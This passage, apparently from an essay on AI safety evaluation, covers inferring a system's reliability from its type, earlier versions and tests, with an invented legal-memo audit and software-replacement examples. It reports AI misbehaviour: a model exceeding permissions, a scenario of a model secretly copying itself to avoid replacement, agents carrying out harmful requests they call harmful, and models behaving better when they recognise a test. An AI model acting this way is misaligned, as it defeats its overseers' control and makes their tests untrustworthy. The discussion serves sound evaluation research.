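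Reynolds works through a complete audit, with invented results, for an employment-law group in Ontario. The group wants an AI tool to draft memos on whether termination clauses are enforceable and on how much notice a dismissed employee should get. Before seeing any results, the group decides to trust a kind of memo only if the 95% upper limit on the defect rate after review is below 3% and every remaining citation leads to a real source. The group tests 200 requests of each kind, both with ordinary search results and with irrelevant cases added.

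| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

If the group had treated "employment law" as a single type of request, it would have found 19 defective memos among the 400 with ordinary search results, a rate of 4.75%. The actual rates for the two types it combined were 0.5% and 9%. The two rows for termination clauses differ by one defect. This isn't evidence that irrelevant cases lead to more defects after review, but the group needs more data before it can trust the tool under those conditions.

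The local study doesn't confirm that the developer's benchmark predicts good memos, because the group tested only one tool. That tool's score is the same for every request, so it can't explain which memos go wrong. Reynolds calls the relation between the study and the benchmark *replacement*, because the group can now decide without the benchmark. Direct evidence can replace a type in the same way. Once a firm has tested enough of a tool's own work, the behavior of other retrieval tools matters much less.

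Reynolds acknowledges that someone can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes, just as someone defending the claim that tools are honest can keep adding subclasses. Evaluators can limit this by writing the claim down before testing. No one yet knows whether using the audit improves people's decisions, and Reynolds recommends studying that.

### Earlier versions were safe, so this one is

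Lee and colleagues' example of an inductive argument in a safety case is that a new version of a language model is safe because people have used two earlier versions safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. Their similar example of an argument from analogy is that a diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used another tool with the same architecture and data checks for two years. They warn that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour and that analogies weaken as systems diverge. They also found that safety cases often compare a system with a baseline without stating how safe the baseline has been shown to be.

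A new version may also be worse. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, Mistral-Large-3 exceeded its permissions about twice as often as Mistral-Large-2.

Engineers have faced the same problem with older kinds of software. US regulators have a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much an old system's record can support such claims about its replacement, in cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its safety software.

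Suppose we know that the old system fails with probability p each time someone needs it, and we are confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the expected failure probability of the new system could be as high as

1 − (1 − p)c

If the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and we are 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's chance of failing on a given use could be as high as about 10%. This worst case is extreme, since it assumes that a worse system would fail every time, and a few tests would rule that out. Still, the old system's excellent record hardly matters while there is a 10% chance that the new one is worse.

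Littlewood and colleagues also found that the old system's record can make us too optimistic even if we are certain that the new system is no worse. In an invented example, we think there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in 10,000 uses and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. The new version is equally good if the old system was the more reliable kind, but if it was the less reliable kind, the developers have improved it to one failure in 100. The new version then passes 100 tests.

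If the old system was of the bad kind, the improved one fails once in 100 uses and had about a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. Allowing for this, we should expect about one failure in 2,000 uses. If we relied on our beliefs about the old system instead, the tests would practically rule out the bad kind, since a system that fails once in 10 uses would almost never pass 100 tests. We would then expect only one failure in 10,000 uses.

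We shouldn't ignore the old system's record either. IEC 61508, a safety standard, accepts evidence of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this is arguably too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They compare several reasons for thinking that a new system is no worse. If engineers add an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. Fixing known bugs may introduce others. A replacement built by better methods will probably be better, but even a good process sometimes produces a bad system.

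These reasons also apply to AI. A filter that only blocks answers should not add harmful ones, so a developer can carry over much of the evidence about the model behind it. A filter that passes the request to another model can add new failures. Retraining is more like building a replacement, so the developer needs much more new evidence.

Lee and colleagues describe another argument that looks like a deduction. A developer shows that a system follows the company's safety framework and adds that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". It follows that the system poses no unacceptable risks, but the second premise is a claim that no member of a type fails, and it is as hard to prove as any other claim of that kind.

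### From tested situations to untested ones

Even if we assess the exact version that people will use, they will use it in situations that nobody tested. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Anyone who infers from the answers that an agent is safe assumes that the model will behave the same way inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and memory and turns its output into actions. They also assume that its behaviour in some situations is a good guide to its behaviour in others.

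Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the first problem with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire might state this in a few sentences and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to infer it from an email mixed in with colleagues' lunch plans and a fire safety policy, without a list of possible actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chats often carry them out as agents, and an experiment in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary, but Mythos 5 later showed the same gap when it said that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

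The second assumption affects realistic tests too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a car behaves similarly in many situations, while we can't assume this of an AI agent with a large range of possible actions. So even if a few tests are enough to show that a car is safe to drive, they may not be enough for an agent. We could add that engineers know why a car's brakes work, so they can tell which differences matter, such as ice on the road. Evaluators rarely know why a language model behaves as it does. A few serious failures may also be enough to make an agent unsafe, however well it behaves the rest of the time.

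Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by making tests harder than ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 10% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones. If half the test requests are hard, it fails on 5.5% of requests in the test. If only a tenth of users' requests are hard, it fails on 1.9% in use, so the test result is a safe overestimate. Salako and colleagues point out that this argument requires the failure rate for each kind of request to be the same in both settings. If the model recognises the test and fails on only 1% of its hard requests, evaluators will measure 1% while users still experience 1.9%.

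Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend checking the tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If a test fails to flag these models, passing it is little evidence that another model is safe. A test that flags them in many scaffolds and situations has some value, though a model that hides its behaviour might still pass.

In the meantime, evaluators can at least limit their claims to what they tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives similar advice for studies of how AI affects people's work. It treats a single study as evidence about one configuration and recommends that researchers name the people, task, setting and AI system to which the result should apply. Evaluators could likewise name the versions, scaffolds and situations to which a safety claim about a type should apply.

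### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers can reasonably object that they can't wait for tests of 299 unrelated models, which may not exist. They have to decide what to release and how to protect it, and the risk exists whether or not they estimate it. If all they know about a new system is its type, the record of that type is their best starting point.

This is right, and it justifies more than the first claim in the table. A developer can also use a type to decide how much testing a system needs. Suppose a new system belongs to the class in scheme A where 36% of systems invent sources, and it passes a test that catches the failure 80% of the time. The chance that it has the failure falls from 36% to about 10%. For a system in the other class, the same result lowers the chance from 4% to about 0.8%. The first system would need to pass three tests to get below 1%, while the second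 needs to pass only one. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the failure, which may not be true if the system recognises them all.

But the starting estimate for a type with a clean record should still be above zero. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. Under this rule, after n clean models, the chance that the next one has the failure is 1/(n + 2). That is 4.5% after 20 independent models, or 12.5% if those 20 count as only six independent ones. Both are well above the 1.25% at which the €10,000 test becomes worthwhile. By this rule, a developer would need the equivalent of at least 78 independent clean models before skipping the test.

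Other evidence is also often a better starting point than a type. The results of a model's close relatives predicted its benchmark scores about twice as well as its architecture and size did. An outsider who knows only the product's name may have to rely on the family's record. The developer knows what it changed since the last version, so if it relies on the family's record when it could check its own training history, it is using weaker evidence than it has.

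An organisation that has to act soon can still release a system in stages. Reynolds suggests that a firm with few resources could run a small test on old files, then let the tool work alongside its lawyers without sending the tool's memos to clients. It could then authorise a narrow use and widen it as evidence accumulates. An AI developer could similarly start with a few users or require human approval for risky actions. These steps help only with failures that people can notice and reverse. If one failure could do permanent damage, the developer would need strong evidence about the system itself before release, because monitoring would reveal the problem too late.
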